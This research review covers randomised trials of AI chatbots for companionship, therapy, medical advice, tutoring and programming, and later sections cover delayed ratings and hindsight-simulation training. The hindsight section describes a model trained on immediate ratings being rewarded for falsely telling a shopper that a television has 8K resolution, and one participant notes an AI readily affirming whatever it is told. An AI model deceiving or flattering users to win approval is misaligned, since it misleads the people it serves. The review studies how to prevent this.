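In a longer study reported by PsyPost, researchers surveyed 2,149 adults in four English-speaking countries every four months for a year about their loneliness and their use of chatbots for company or advice. People who used chatbots more tended to be lonelier later, and lonelier people tended to use chatbots more later, though both links were small. Dunigan Folk, one of the researchers, told 404 Media that the pattern suggests a feedback loop, but that other changes in people's lives could explain it. Only 979 people completed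 all four surveys.

### People who would have chosen an AI

People in all these trials were told to talk to an AI, whether or not they wanted to. Those who seek out an AI may benefit more from it, in which case the trials understate how much it helps its actual users.

Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) report two experiments in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*. They asked people to recall a recent emotional experience and say whether they would prefer to discuss it with an AI or a human stranger. About two-thirds preferred the AI. The researchers then randomly assigned each person to a five-minute conversation with one or the other, regardless of preference. They told both the AI and the human listeners to be supportive and empathetic.

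Among people who had wanted the AI, those who got it were 1.2 points more satisfied than those who got a stranger. They also found it more empathetic and enjoyable. Among people who had wanted a person, the AI's advantage in satisfaction was about 0.5 points, and it had no clear advantage on the other ratings. An automated check rated the AI as equally empathetic towards both groups, so the groups seem to have judged similar replies differently.

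This is good evidence that choice affects approval. But Shi and colleagues asked for the ratings straight after the chat and did not measure whether anyone was less lonely a week later. The French participants also liked their conversations but did not benefit from them.

People who would have chosen the AI could benefit from it even if a trial finds no benefit on average. Suppose that being assigned an AI lowers well-being by 0.05 standard deviations on average, but raises it by 0.05 among people who would have chosen it. If those people make up 70% of the trial, everyone else must lose about 0.28 on average, which is hard to believe for a short daily chat. If they make up only 25%, everyone else must lose about 0.08, which is quite possible.

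Both shares are realistic, because the share of people who prefer an AI depends on the alternative. Most people in the experiments preferred an AI to a stranger. The ChatGPT study with 981 people did not limit the human option to strangers. At the start, 25% said they would choose an AI for personal matters and 82% said they would choose a human (they could choose both). So a minority in the French trial could have benefited without the results showing it. The best way to find out would be to record people's preferences, assign the AI at random, and compare loneliness a month later within each preference group. The French researchers planned separate analyses by age, sex, relationship status, remote work and starting loneliness, but not by whether people wanted to talk to an AI.

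Preferences also change with use. After one conversation with an AI, 70% of people in the experiments said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 46% of those who had talked to a stranger. In the month-long study, the share of the personal-conversation group who would take a personal matter to an AI rose from 32% to 43%, while the share who would take it to a human fell from 83% to 72%. Neither figure changed much in the group that had non-personal conversations. So some people who would not have chosen an AI at the start of a trial may want one by the end.

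These figures describe people who kept to the programme. Of the 2,539 people who enrolled in that study, the researchers excluded hundreds for missing daily tasks or surveys, so the results may leave out people who disliked the conversations.

A trial can also take AI away from people who already use it. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. The 14-day group became slightly less lonely than the one-day group (estimated effect −0.10). They also saw more people in person and spent more time socialising. Some said they had asked other people for help with tasks they would normally have given to an AI.

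The difference persisted two weeks after they had gone back to using AI (estimate −0.16). That is odd if they benefited from going without AI, though they may have kept up the contacts they had made. Everyone had agreed to give up AI for at least a day, so the two groups should have been equally willing to try.

These people had chosen to use AI, so forced use can't explain the result. But 84% of them used it mainly to be more productive, so the trial is weak evidence about people who turn to a chatbot for comfort. The trial also left out much of what they gained from AI. Someone who finishes work an hour earlier with ChatGPT might reasonably accept being a little lonelier in exchange.

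### Chatbots as treatment

The results look better when people have a recognised mental health problem and the chatbot is designed to treat it. Heinz, Mackin and colleagues (2025) tested a chatbot called Therabot in *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*. A team at Dartmouth College built Therabot by further training open language models on example therapy conversations. The trial had 210 adults with symptoms of depression or anxiety, or at high risk of an eating disorder. For four weeks, 106 used Therabot while 104 stayed on a waiting list.

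| Average change in score | Therabot | Waiting list | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Depression, 4 weeks | −6.1 | −2.6 | −3.5 |
| Depression, 8 weeks | −7.9 | −4.2 | −3.7 |
| Anxiety, 4 weeks | −2.3 | −0.1 | −2.2 |
| Anxiety, 8 weeks | −3.2 | −1.1 | −2.1 |

A benefit of 3.5 points on the depression scale is about twice the 1.7-point threshold for feeling better among people with moderate depression. People at risk of an eating disorder also improved more with Therabot than on the waiting list. Along with these improvements, participants approved of the chatbot. They used it for more than six hours on average and rated their bond with it about as highly as patients typically rate their bond with a human therapist.

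The waiting list is a weak comparison because people on it had no one to talk to for those six hours. The trial therefore can't show how much of the improvement came from Therabot's therapeutic methods and how much from regular attention or expecting to get better. The researchers also monitored the conversations and could step in if someone was in danger, a safeguard that most chatbots for home use don't offer.

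Pooled results from other trials are less impressive. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots* pools trials of chatbots that use cognitive behavioural therapy, which teaches people to change unhelpful thoughts and habits. In ten trials with 1,301 people, the chatbots reduced depression by 0.40 standard deviations, with a plausible range from 0.17 to 0.62. In eight trials with 1,161 people, they reduced anxiety by only 0.03 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance.

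*Efficacy, User Engagement, and Acceptability of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Oriented Psychological Chatbots* reports somewhat better results for anxiety. The average reduction was 0.28 standard deviations against passive comparisons, such as a waiting list, and 0.18 against active ones. Chatbots that followed fixed rules reduced anxiety by 0.33 and AI-based ones by 0.16. Neither difference was statistically significant, but the results don't support the idea that more advanced chatbots treat anxiety better.

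ReachMD's *Conversational AI Agent Eases Psychiatric Symptoms In Randomized Trial* (2026) reports that distressed university students were randomly assigned to 12 weeks of a conversational AI, face-to-face group therapy or a waiting list. Students who used the AI ended up less anxious than those in group therapy. Those who felt a stronger bond with the AI used it more, and through that use tended to improve more, though feeling better may also have strengthened the bond.

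This is a much tougher comparison than a waiting list, but it doesn't show that AI is better than therapists in general. A group meets at set times and its members share the therapist's attention, while a chatbot is available at any hour and responds to one person. Very anxious students may also find it hard to speak in a group. According to Psychiatric News, the researchers think AI is probably best suited as "an adjunct or early intervention tool".

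Results for new mothers conflict. Shroff (2026), in *AI health chatbot shows no benefit for perinatal anxiety or depression*, reports on a trial in which a health chatbot for new and expectant mothers had no effect on anxiety or depression over a year. 2 Minute Medicine, which published Shroff's report, also covered a trial of the therapy chatbot Woebot with 184 women who had given birth in the previous six months and screened positive for symptoms. Those who used Woebot improved much more over six weeks than those on a waiting list.

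Both results could be right. Low mood after a birth often lifts with time, so a chatbot that speeds up recovery could make a large difference at six weeks and none after a year. The women would still have benefited by spending fewer months depressed, but a single measurement at the end of the year would not show it.

A trial's result also depends on who takes part. Shroff notes that about one in eight women has symptoms of depression around the time of a birth. If a chatbot reduced depression by 0.40 standard deviations in those women and had no effect on the rest, the average effect would be only 0.05 standard deviations, and a trial would need about 6,400 women per group to have a good chance of detecting it. Women who are well have few symptoms to reduce, so a chatbot offered to everyone can appear ineffective even if it helps those who need it.

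### Medical advice at home

In trials of medical advice, researchers have compared an AI's medical knowledge with the benefit people get from using it. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK short descriptions of a medical problem, such as a sudden severe headache, and asked them to imagine it was theirs. Doctors had written the ten cases and agreed on the right response to each. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, on a five-step scale from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance.

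Three groups could consult an AI (GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+). The fourth group used whatever they would normally use at home, often a search engine. Bean and colleagues also gave the cases directly to the three models.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The models alone (average) | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Less than 34.5% | Less than 44.2% |

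People who used an AI did no better than the comparison group on either task. The models had most of the medical knowledge they needed to name the conditions, but much of it did not reach users in conversation. Some users left out important symptoms, as patients do with doctors, and the models often failed to ask. Small differences in how people described the same problem could lead to very different advice. Even when a model mentioned a relevant condition, it might be one of several suggestions, and the user had to decide which to believe.

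A developer who tested only the models would therefore have greatly overestimated how much they helped. Bean and colleagues also tried simulated patients, which did better than the real people. Without a comparison group using its usual methods, a developer might also have mistaken 34% for an improvement.

The participants weren't ill, however. Someone with a real headache knows more about it than someone who has read a paragraph describing one, and has a stronger reason to keep asking questions. But real patients may also be frightened, in pain, or hoping to hear that nothing is wrong. The trial also measured only hypothetical decisions, so it doesn't show how many people would have acted on them or come to harm.

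### Advice to clinicians in Nairobi

AI may help patients more if a trained clinician handles the conversation. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) studied 39,849 visits to 15 Penda Health clinics in Nairobi. OpenAI carried out the study with Penda, the company that runs the clinics. Some clinicians had AI Consult, a tool that used GPT-4o to check their notes during the visit. It showed a green light if it found no problems, yellow for advice the clinician could choose to read, and red for a problem the clinician had to look at before going on.

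Independent doctors then reviewed a sample of more than 5,000 visits. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. All the clinicians with the tool who answered a survey said it improved the quality of their care, and 75% said the improvement was substantial.

When Penda followed up with patients, 3.8% of those whose clinicians had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that chance could explain.

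The tool may still have made a difference to patients. Most people who visit a primary care clinic recover whatever the clinician does, so even a real reduction in errors would affect few of them within days. By the usual calculation, a trial would need about 25,000 patients in each group to have a good chance of detecting a fall from 4.3% to 3.8%. The study had fewer than 40,000 visits in total, and not every patient answered.

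The error figures are also limited because the doctors judged care from the written notes. If the tool prompted a clinician to write down a question she had already asked, her notes would improve without any change in her patient's care. Some errors also matter far more than others. A count of errors is a reasonable guide to the quality of care, but it can't replace evidence about patients' health. After the study, Penda began working with the health organisation PATH on a randomised trial designed to measure patient outcomes.

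### Results that depend on older models

Most of these trials used models that developers have since replaced. The British medical trial, the Nairobi clinics and the month-long trial of daily ChatGPT conversations all used GPT-4o. Sam used the smaller GPT-4o mini, and Therabot used even older models. The French participants chose their own tools, but the trial's public registry entry, *Generative AI Use and Loneliness*, lists their conversations as planned for January and February 2026, so those tools are out of date too.

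The medical results depend most on which model was used. The British trial's percentages are for three models from 2024. A newer model that asks better questions and gives one clear recommendation could close much of the gap, but researchers would have to test this with people, because the old models also looked excellent when they answered alone. In Nairobi, a newer model would probably catch more mistakes, but clinicians would still have to read its warnings and act on them.

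The findings on loneliness seem less likely to change. Sam already showed more empathy than the human partners and still did no better than a diary, so more empathy alone would probably not help. A newer chatbot might do better if it encouraged people to see their friends, but none of these trials tested that. The effect of choice on ratings doesn't seem to depend on one model either. Shi and colleagues used GPT-4o in one experiment and Claude Opus 4.6, released almost two years later, in the other. In the combined results, people preferred the AI's support mainly when they had asked for an AI.

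## Trials of AI help with learning and work

Researchers can mark a maths exam or check whether a jobseeker found work without relying on the person's own account, as they must when measuring loneliness. Trials of AI help with learning and work can therefore compare what people thought the help did for them with what it actually did. Some people judged the help accurately, but in several trials people thought it had worked when it had not.

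### Learning more and feeling it less

Students misjudged their own learning before they had chatbots. *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning* (Deslauriers et al., 2019) compared two ways of teaching introductory physics at Harvard. Experienced, highly rated instructors lectured in the passive classes, while students in the active classes worked on problems in groups and got feedback from the instructor. The content and handouts were identical, and the researchers assigned students at random. Each student took one class of each kind, according to meristem's summary for teachers, *Actively engaged students don’t realise how much they’re learning*.

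Students learned more in the active classes but believed they had learned more from the lectures. In interviews described in The Hechinger Report's *College students often don't know when they're learning*, some students called the active teaching "disjointed" and worried that nobody would correct their mistakes. Struggling with a problem shows a student what she doesn't understand, while a clear lecture can hide those gaps until the exam. Louis Deslauriers told the Harvard Gazette (2019) that this could explain why student evaluations seem unrelated to how much students learn.

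A chatbot can explain things as smoothly as a good lecturer. It can also do the exercise for the student, who then doesn't have to struggle with it at all.

### High-school mathematics with and without GPT-4

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) tested two chatbots based on GPT-4 with nearly 1,000 students at a large high school in Turkey. The trial ran in about fifty classrooms in autumn 2023, with four 90-minute sessions (PsyPost, *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*). Some students practised with a plain chatbot much like ChatGPT, some with a tutor version that gave teacher-designed hints and did not reveal the answers, and the rest without AI. All then took a test without AI.

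During practice, students with the plain chatbot solved 48% more problems correctly than those without AI, and students with the tutor solved 127% more, according to KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests*. On the test, the plain chatbot's users scored 17% lower than students who had practiced without AI, while the tutor's users scored about the same as that group. A developer who looked only at the practice results would have concluded that both chatbots helped students learn mathematics, and that the tutor helped them learn a great deal.

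*Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, an earlier version of the paper, suggests that students used the plain chatbot as a "crutch" and so did worse when working without it. They did not seem to realise this. Knowledge at Wharton reports that students who used AI, including high achievers, were too optimistic about their learning.

Both chatbots used the same model, and the researchers chose at random who got which, so the trial is good evidence that the design of the help matters. It is weaker evidence that the tutor was harmless. Fan (2026) points out in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, a review of such trials, that finding no detectable loss in the tutor group does not establish that there was none.

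*Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning* (2026) reports a smaller trial in a course on mathematical proof, where 75 students got early access to AI support and 78 had to wait. Early access raised homework marks. On the next exam, which everyone took without AI, the students with early access averaged 70.0 and the others 71.5, a difference that chance could explain.

### Programmers learning a new library

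Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied 52 programmers, mostly freelance or professional developers, who had to learn Trio, a library (a collection of ready-made code) that none of them had used. The programmers had up to 35 minutes for two programming tasks. Half could ask an assistant based on GPT-4o, which could write complete solutions to both tasks. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

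The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the others 67%, by Anthropic's account of the study, which the researchers carried out through one of the company's programmes. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code. Programmers without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them alone, which probably taught them how. (The gap is 17 percentage points. The 17% in the Turkish trial is a relative fall, so the two figures aren't comparable.)

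The AI group gained little in return for this loss. They took about 23 minutes on average, compared with 25 for the others, and the difference could be due to chance. But four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time on the second task, while everyone with AI finished it.

These programmers judged their own learning more accurately than the Turkish students did. Those who worked without AI correctly reported learning more. Programmers in both groups enjoyed the work, so asking about enjoyment would not have revealed the difference in learning.

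Shen and Tamkin also watched recordings of the participants' screens and sorted most of the AI users by how they had used it.

| Use of the AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Asked for code and pasted it in | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had the AI repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
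| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Got code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

The people who asked only about concepts did about as well as those without AI, and were no slower. But the groups are tiny, and the people who chose to ask about concepts might have learned more in any case, so others might not get the same results by using AI this way.

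### When AI raised later scores

The best evidence that access to AI can improve what people later do without it comes from Contractor and Reyes (2026), *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*. They gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay on it. They randomly chose which computer rooms allowed AI, and supervisors made sure students in the other rooms didn't use it. About 70% of the students with access used it. All the students took a short test immediately afterwards, then took another test and wrote a second essay about a week later, all without AI.

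| | Without AI | Gain with access to AI | Gain in standard deviations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Test straight afterwards | 56.3% | 7.2 points | 0.28 |
| Test a week later | 50.0% | 3.9 points | 0.21 |
| First essay (AI allowed for one group) | – | – | 0.34 |
| Second essay (no AI for anyone) | – | – | 0.24 |

Only the second essay can show learning, because the AI may have written part of the first. Students who had used AI a week earlier still wrote better second essays, but the size of the effect is uncertain because 211 people is a small sample for measuring effects like these. A week is also short compared with a school year.

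Both this experiment and Shen and Tamkin's gave people 35 minutes and GPT-4o, but the results were opposite. One likely reason is that Shen and Tamkin told programmers to finish as fast as they could and paid them a flat fee, while Contractor and Reyes told students that their main task was to learn and rewarded them for doing well. People have good reason to let the AI do the work when they want to finish, and to ask it for explanations when they expect a test. This explanation is still a guess, because no experiment has yet varied only the instructions.

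The students' chat logs are consistent with this. Most of the AI users worked with the AI, mainly by asking it to explain things. About 9% had it do the work for them, and their advantage on the first essay was gone by the second. Like the programmers, these students chose how to use the AI rather than being randomly assigned a way to use it. Fan notes the same weakness across the field, where researchers have randomly assigned kinds of chatbot but not how much of the thinking people do themselves.

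The students also estimated how much AI changed their test scores. On average, the estimates of students who had been allowed to use AI were close to the measured effect, while students who had not been allowed to use it were too optimistic.

Trials of purpose-built AI tutors are also encouraging. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) compared Medly, an AI tutoring platform, with ordinary revision for GCSE science exams, which pupils in England take at about 16. Pupils with Medly averaged 13.95 marks on the later test, compared with 11.39 for the others, an advantage of 0.33 standard deviations.

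However, only 644 of the 929 pupils who began the trial took that test, and more dropped out of the group without Medly (33%) than the group with it (28%). If the pupils who left the group without Medly were unusually able, their absence would explain part of the lead. In the worst case, the extra pupils who stayed with Medly were all top scorers. Removing them would cut the advantage to about 0.17 standard deviations, assuming that scores follow a bell curve and that otherwise the same kinds of pupil left both groups. So unequal drop-out could account for about half of the result, but probably not all of it.

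Other researchers have compared AI with human tutors, which is a harder test. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), a trial by Google and the learning platform Eedi with 165 pupils at five UK schools, pupils who had help from Google's LearnLM solved 66.2% of new problems on later topics, compared with 60.7% for those with human tutors alone. *StudentBench* (2026) found equivalent gains from AI and human tutors among students preparing for the GRE, an American exam for postgraduate admission. These results suggest that AI could replace a tutor for this kind of work, but comparing the two doesn't show how much more either helps than studying alone.

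### Experienced programmers and the clock

Studies of AI at work usually test whether people get more done while they have it. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) found that even experts can be badly wrong about whether AI helps them. Researchers at METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, had sixteen experienced programmers list 246 real tasks from large public software projects they had worked on for five years on average. For nearly every task, a simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI. When they could, most used the code editor Cursor with models from early 2025.

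The table applies the results to a task that would take 100 minutes without AI.

| | Time with AI allowed |
| --- | --- |
| Economists' forecast | 61 minutes |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 62 minutes |
| The programmers' own forecast | 76 minutes |
| The programmers' estimate after the study | 80 minutes |
| Measured | 119 minutes |

The true slowdown could have been anywhere from 2% to 39%, but even 2% is far from the 20% time saving the programmers believed they had made. They believed this even though they had finished the tasks and knew how long the work had taken. Perhaps it felt quicker because it took less effort.

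The measured times were also self-reported, although the researchers could check them against screen recordings. The programmers only had to record how long each task took, whereas the estimate at the end required them to imagine how long the same tasks would have taken without AI. People can report an outcome accurately and still misjudge the benefit.

Becker and colleagues did not conclude that AI slows programmers in general. The programmers in their trial knew their projects extremely well, the projects had strict standards, and over half of the programmers had never used Cursor before. The models they used are also long out of date.

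### Measuring faster tools

Better AI tools made METR's first trial harder to repeat. METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025, with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. The ten who had also taken part in the first trial now took 18% less time with AI than without it (plausible range 38% less to 9% more). The 47 new participants took 4% less time (15% less to 9% more).

METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Some programmers refused to take part because they no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, though a cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour may also have put people off. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. Others worked on something else while an AI agent was running, so it was unclear how many hours a task had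 taken.

Suppose a programmer has ten tasks. Eight take 2 hours each with or without AI, and the other two take 2 hours each with AI and 20 without. AI cuts the total from 56 hours to 20. If she leaves the two tasks that AI speeds up out of a trial, the trial will show no time saved.

Asking her how much time AI saves can produce the opposite error. She might say 36 hours, but without AI she might never have attempted the two long tasks, because they weren't worth 40 hours of her time. Her gain is what the finished tasks are worth to her, minus the 4 hours she spent on them.

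METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April. The typical respondent reported working 3 times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the wording of the question. METR doubts even the lower figures. Its own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported smaller gains than any other group. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. METR could inspect the public work of two of them, and judged that both had exaggerated.

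Estimates from work records have a similar problem. In *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026), METR used records of seven staff members' sessions with an AI coding agent and estimated that the agent made the recorded tasks 1.5 to 13 times faster. METR treats this as a soft upper limit on the real gain because the records cover only the tasks people chose to give the AI.

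One solution is to give everyone the same task. In a pilot for METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours of active work to make a program for training AI models run faster. METR randomly gave each of them one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast. Participants couldn't hold back tasks, and none had to work without AI. But because everyone had AI, the pilot can't show how much either model helps compared with having none, and one task may not represent the rest of a researcher's job.

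### CVs, hiring and business results

Finishing sooner is only a step towards what many people want from help with work, such as a job or a higher income. Wiles, Munyikwa and Horton (2023) measured hiring in *Algorithmic Writing Assistance on Jobseekers’ Resumes Increases Hires*. They randomly gave some of the nearly half a million jobseekers on an online job market help with writing their CVs. The tool, which came before the current chatbots, suggested corrections to spelling and grammar (MIT, *Job seekers with AI-boosted resumes more likely to be hired*, 2023) but did not write text.

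Jobseekers with the tool were 8% more likely to find work, and their wages were 10% higher. If 100 in every 1,000 would have found work without it, about 108 would have with it. The researchers found no sign that employers were less satisfied with the people they hired, which is some evidence against the worry that better writing hides weaker candidates. Two of the three researchers were consultants for the job market they studied.

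This is an unusually direct measure of benefit, but the two groups were competing with each other. Some jobseekers with the tool may have won jobs that would otherwise have gone to people without it. The comparison group would then have done worse than if nobody had had the tool, making the benefit look too large. Any such advantage would shrink once everyone's CV was free of mistakes.

Shen and Tamkin cite a 2024 study by Otis and colleagues in which small business owners in Kenya got business advice from GPT-4. Business results improved for owners who had been doing well and got worse for those who had been struggling.

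### Performance with the AI and ability without it

Psychologists distinguish performance during practice from learning, which is the change that lasts and carries over to new conditions. Fan cites research showing that either can improve without the other. Practice that feels hard often teaches more than practice that goes smoothly, which would explain both the physics students' mistake and the plain chatbot's effect on the Turkish students.

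A trial can measure how well people do a task with AI or how well they can do it without AI. The right measure depends on the person's goal. Homework is meant to help a student learn, so the relevant measure is how well she can do the work without AI. But someone who wants to read a single letter in Portuguese needs only an accurate translation, unless she also needs to learn the language.

Most work falls between the two. A programmer who will always have AI could reasonably say that only his output with it matters, just as accountants aren't judged on their long division. This argument is good when the tool is dependable and he has no other use for the skill. It is weaker when he has to check the AI's work, because the AI users in Shen and Tamkin's trial fell furthest behind at finding errors. More reliable AI will reduce the need for checking, but a programmer who can't find errors will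 also struggle to judge when the AI is reliable enough to stop checking.

Relying on AI can also harm a beginner more than an expert, because many skills depend on earlier ones. A pupil who never learns algebra will struggle with calculus, even if an AI solves every equation correctly. An expert may learn from the AI's suggestions. Contractor and Reyes cite a 2026 study by Autor and colleagues in which an AI drafting assistant improved the later unassisted work of senior patent lawyers but not of junior ones.

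Measuring people's ability without AI is becoming harder because they have to stop using it first. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about 25% still did after stricter warnings. Fan points out that companies' records contain millions of conversations but no evidence of whether the users became more capable. Fan proposes linking the records of users who agree to it with their results on separate tests taken without AI. Fan would also randomly vary whether the AI gives these users answers, hints or feedback on their own attempts.

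## Asking again after the consequences are known

A separate test suits a student who wants to learn algebra, but most people who ask an AI for help never take one. They do eventually find out something about how things went, such as whether the landlord paid or the holiday went well. A *delayed rating* is a person's judgement of an AI answer after acting on it and seeing some of the result. A thumbs up at the end of a chat is a forecast, and by the time people give a delayed rating, they have seen whether part of that forecast came true.

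### When to ask, and what

The simplest approach is to ask after a set period. Luettgau and colleagues questioned everyone two to three weeks after their chat with GPT-4o, which is too soon for someone who has applied for a job and rather late for someone who asked what to cook. An event that suggests the person has acted, such as a booking confirmation, can also trigger the question. This timing is usually better, but it misses people for whom nothing happens. If a landlord ignores a tenant's letter, no email arrives, so a tool that waits for one would never ask the tenant about the failure. It is safer to ask after an event or a set period, whichever comes first.

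A single question, such as "How would you rate the answer now?", mixes together whether the person followed the advice, what happened, and what they now think of the advice. It helps to ask about these separately, because someone who ignored the advice has learned little about whether it was good.

Ratings can also change for reasons unrelated to the result. In *Tailored to you*, 992 people talked with an AI about relationships on five consecutive days, and their views of its usefulness and competence changed mainly through repeated use. A follow-up question can help identify why a rating changed. *Safety Nudges* (2026) studied a browser extension that warns chatbot users about risks. The researchers reminded participants how their trust in chatbots had changed between the first and second weeks, then asked whether the later rating reflected the chatbot itself, their experience of using it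 with the extension, or both.

Asking later still requires a comparison group. When Luettgau and colleagues asked people at the follow-up whether the advice they had followed made them feel better, advice about personal problems scored no higher than advice about hobbies.

### How BITE decides to ask again

*Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes BITE, a Chrome extension that uses email as its trigger. Suppose a student asks ChatGPT where to go on holiday.

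1. A language model sorts the conversation into one of nine topics, such as travel, shopping, homework or relationships, or into none of them.
2. If the conversation fits a topic, a pop-up asks the student to rate the response from 1 to 5 for how helpful, accurate, relevant, trustworthy, clear and harmful it was. She can ignore it.
3. When she later reads an email in Gmail, the model sorts that too. If the topics match, BITE compares the words in the email with those in the conversation.
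4. If the words are similar enough, BITE shows her the original exchange and asks whether it influenced her decision and whether she would now rate it differently.
5. BITE also asks whether she will share her browsing history from the time between the conversation and the email.

The comparison in the third step counts each different word once:

similarity = words that appear in both ÷ words that appear in either

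BITE asks again if the similarity is above 0.5, which is a demanding threshold. If the conversation contains 300 different words and the booking email contains 100, the similarity is at most 100 ÷ 300, or 0.33, even if every word of the email also appears in the conversation. A landlord's reply of "Paid this morning" would almost never trigger the question, though an email that closely repeats the AI's draft would trigger it easily.

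The topics are also unreliable. In a test on 200 public conversations, the model chose the right topic 77% of the time. Gebreegziabher and colleagues accept that BITE will miss some related emails and match some unrelated ones, and they treat an email only as a sign that something relevant may have happened.

### What eight people changed their minds about

Eight people, all under 35 and five of them students, used BITE for two weeks. Homework was the topic of 69% of the conversations it captured. Of 182 conversations, 71 received both an immediate and a later rating, on average 44 hours apart.

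| Rating | Went up | Went down | Average change | p-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Relevance | 18 | 36 | −0.32 | Above 0.1 |
| Trust | 8 | 32 | −0.38 | 0.045 |
| Accuracy | 3 | 20 | −0.28 | Above 0.1 |
| Clarity | 0 | 29 | −0.75 | 0.068 |
| Harmfulness | 15 | 0 | +0.21 | 0.083 |

All five ratings became less favourable on average, but only the change in trust was statistically significant at the usual 0.05 level, and just barely. Five independent tests have about a 23% chance of producing at least one significant result even if nothing has changed.

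Judging by the p-values, the test also seems in effect to have compared a handful of people, not 71 ratings. If every rating were independent, 29 falls and no rises in clarity would almost never happen by chance, yet the p-value is 0.068. Counting people is the right approach, because one disillusioned participant can lower many ratings. But it leaves a sample of eight at most, far too small to show how AI users in general revise their judgements.

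Also, no one gave a second rating without a related email, so there is no comparison group for the falls in ratings. High ratings tend to fall the second time anyway, because of regression to the mean. The surveys may also have made people more critical. One participant said that answering them made it more noticeable how readily the AI affirmed whatever it was told.

The interviews are more useful than the statistics because they show what a later judgement can take into account. One participant relied on ChatGPT when confidently telling colleagues about a workplace policy, then learned from one of them that the policy had been repealed. Another (in a conversation that BITE did not rate) followed a recipe, needed YouTube to make sense of it, and ended up with less food than expected. A third raised the ratings for accuracy and relevance after reading several papers for a school project.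 Only the participant with the recipe tried the advice and saw how it turned out. The other two checked the answer or thought about it for longer. An immediate rating misses that too, but it isn't the same as experiencing the consequences.

### The price in privacy

To know when to ask, BITE has to read people's conversations with AI and their email. But it keeps their browsing history (sites, page titles and times) on their computer and asks to share it one event at a time, for a stated period and only for relevant sites. People can judge these requests better than a blanket request on the first day, because they know what they were doing that week. Most participants were comfortable with this, though three of the eight wanted finer control, such as approving individual pages. People who agree to install a tool like BITE probably worry less about privacy than most.

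Email is the harder problem, because the people who wrote to the participants had not agreed to take part. Gebreegziabher and colleagues say the model that sorts the messages is deployed locally, but it has 70 billion parameters, too many to run on most laptops. A public version would need a smaller model or would have to send private messages to a server.

A chatbot could avoid most of this by offering to ask the tenant in three weeks whether the landlord had paid. It would get answers only from people who accepted the offer and then replied, but it would not need access to anyone's inbox.

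### Training on hindsight

Training a model takes thousands of judgements, and waiting weeks for each would be slow. Liang and colleagues avoid the wait with *reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation* (RLHS). The AI gives advice, a real or simulated user acts on it, and a language model simulates the result. Someone rates the advice only after this simulation.

Their argument compares two ways of valuing a conversation. In simplified notation,

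foresight value = average of U(s), with s drawn from the person's belief

hindsight value = average of U(s), with s drawn from the simulator

Here, s is the state of the world, such as whether a television has 8K resolution, and U(s) is how well things go for the person in that state, given what they decide to do. What the AI says can change the person's belief but not the simulator's result, because the simulator draws that result without seeing the conversation.

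Suppose a shopper needs 8K resolution, and there is a 20% chance that a television has it. Buying the television is worth 1 to her if it has 8K and −1 if it doesn't, and not buying is worth 0. If the AI says the television has 8K, she becomes 95% sure that it does and buys it.

| What the AI tells her | What she does | Foresight value | Hindsight value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| It has 8K | Buys | 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90 | 0.20 − 0.80 = −0.60 |
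| The resolution is unknown | Buys nothing | 0 | 0 |

Whether the AI is trained on foresight or hindsight, it influences the buyer's decision. But only training on foresight rewards it for making her too optimistic with a false claim, while training on hindsight rewards the honest answer.

Liang and colleagues also calculate how much a rater misses by judging too early. If each step into the future counts for γ times as much as the one before, the share of the possible total value that lies beyond step N is γ^(N+1). If the person discounts the future by 10% a week, 59% of that value is still to come after four weeks, and less than 1% after a year. At 1% a week, 59% is still to come after a year. A delay of a few weeks may therefore be long enough to judge help with a shopping decision but far too short to judge help with a career.

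### The shopping experiment

Liang and colleagues tested the method mainly in an imaginary online shop. Each customer had one absolute requirement and a choice of three products whose features only the chatbot could see. The measure of success, which they call *true utility*, was

- 0 if the customer bought nothing
- −1 if the customer bought something that didn't meet the requirement
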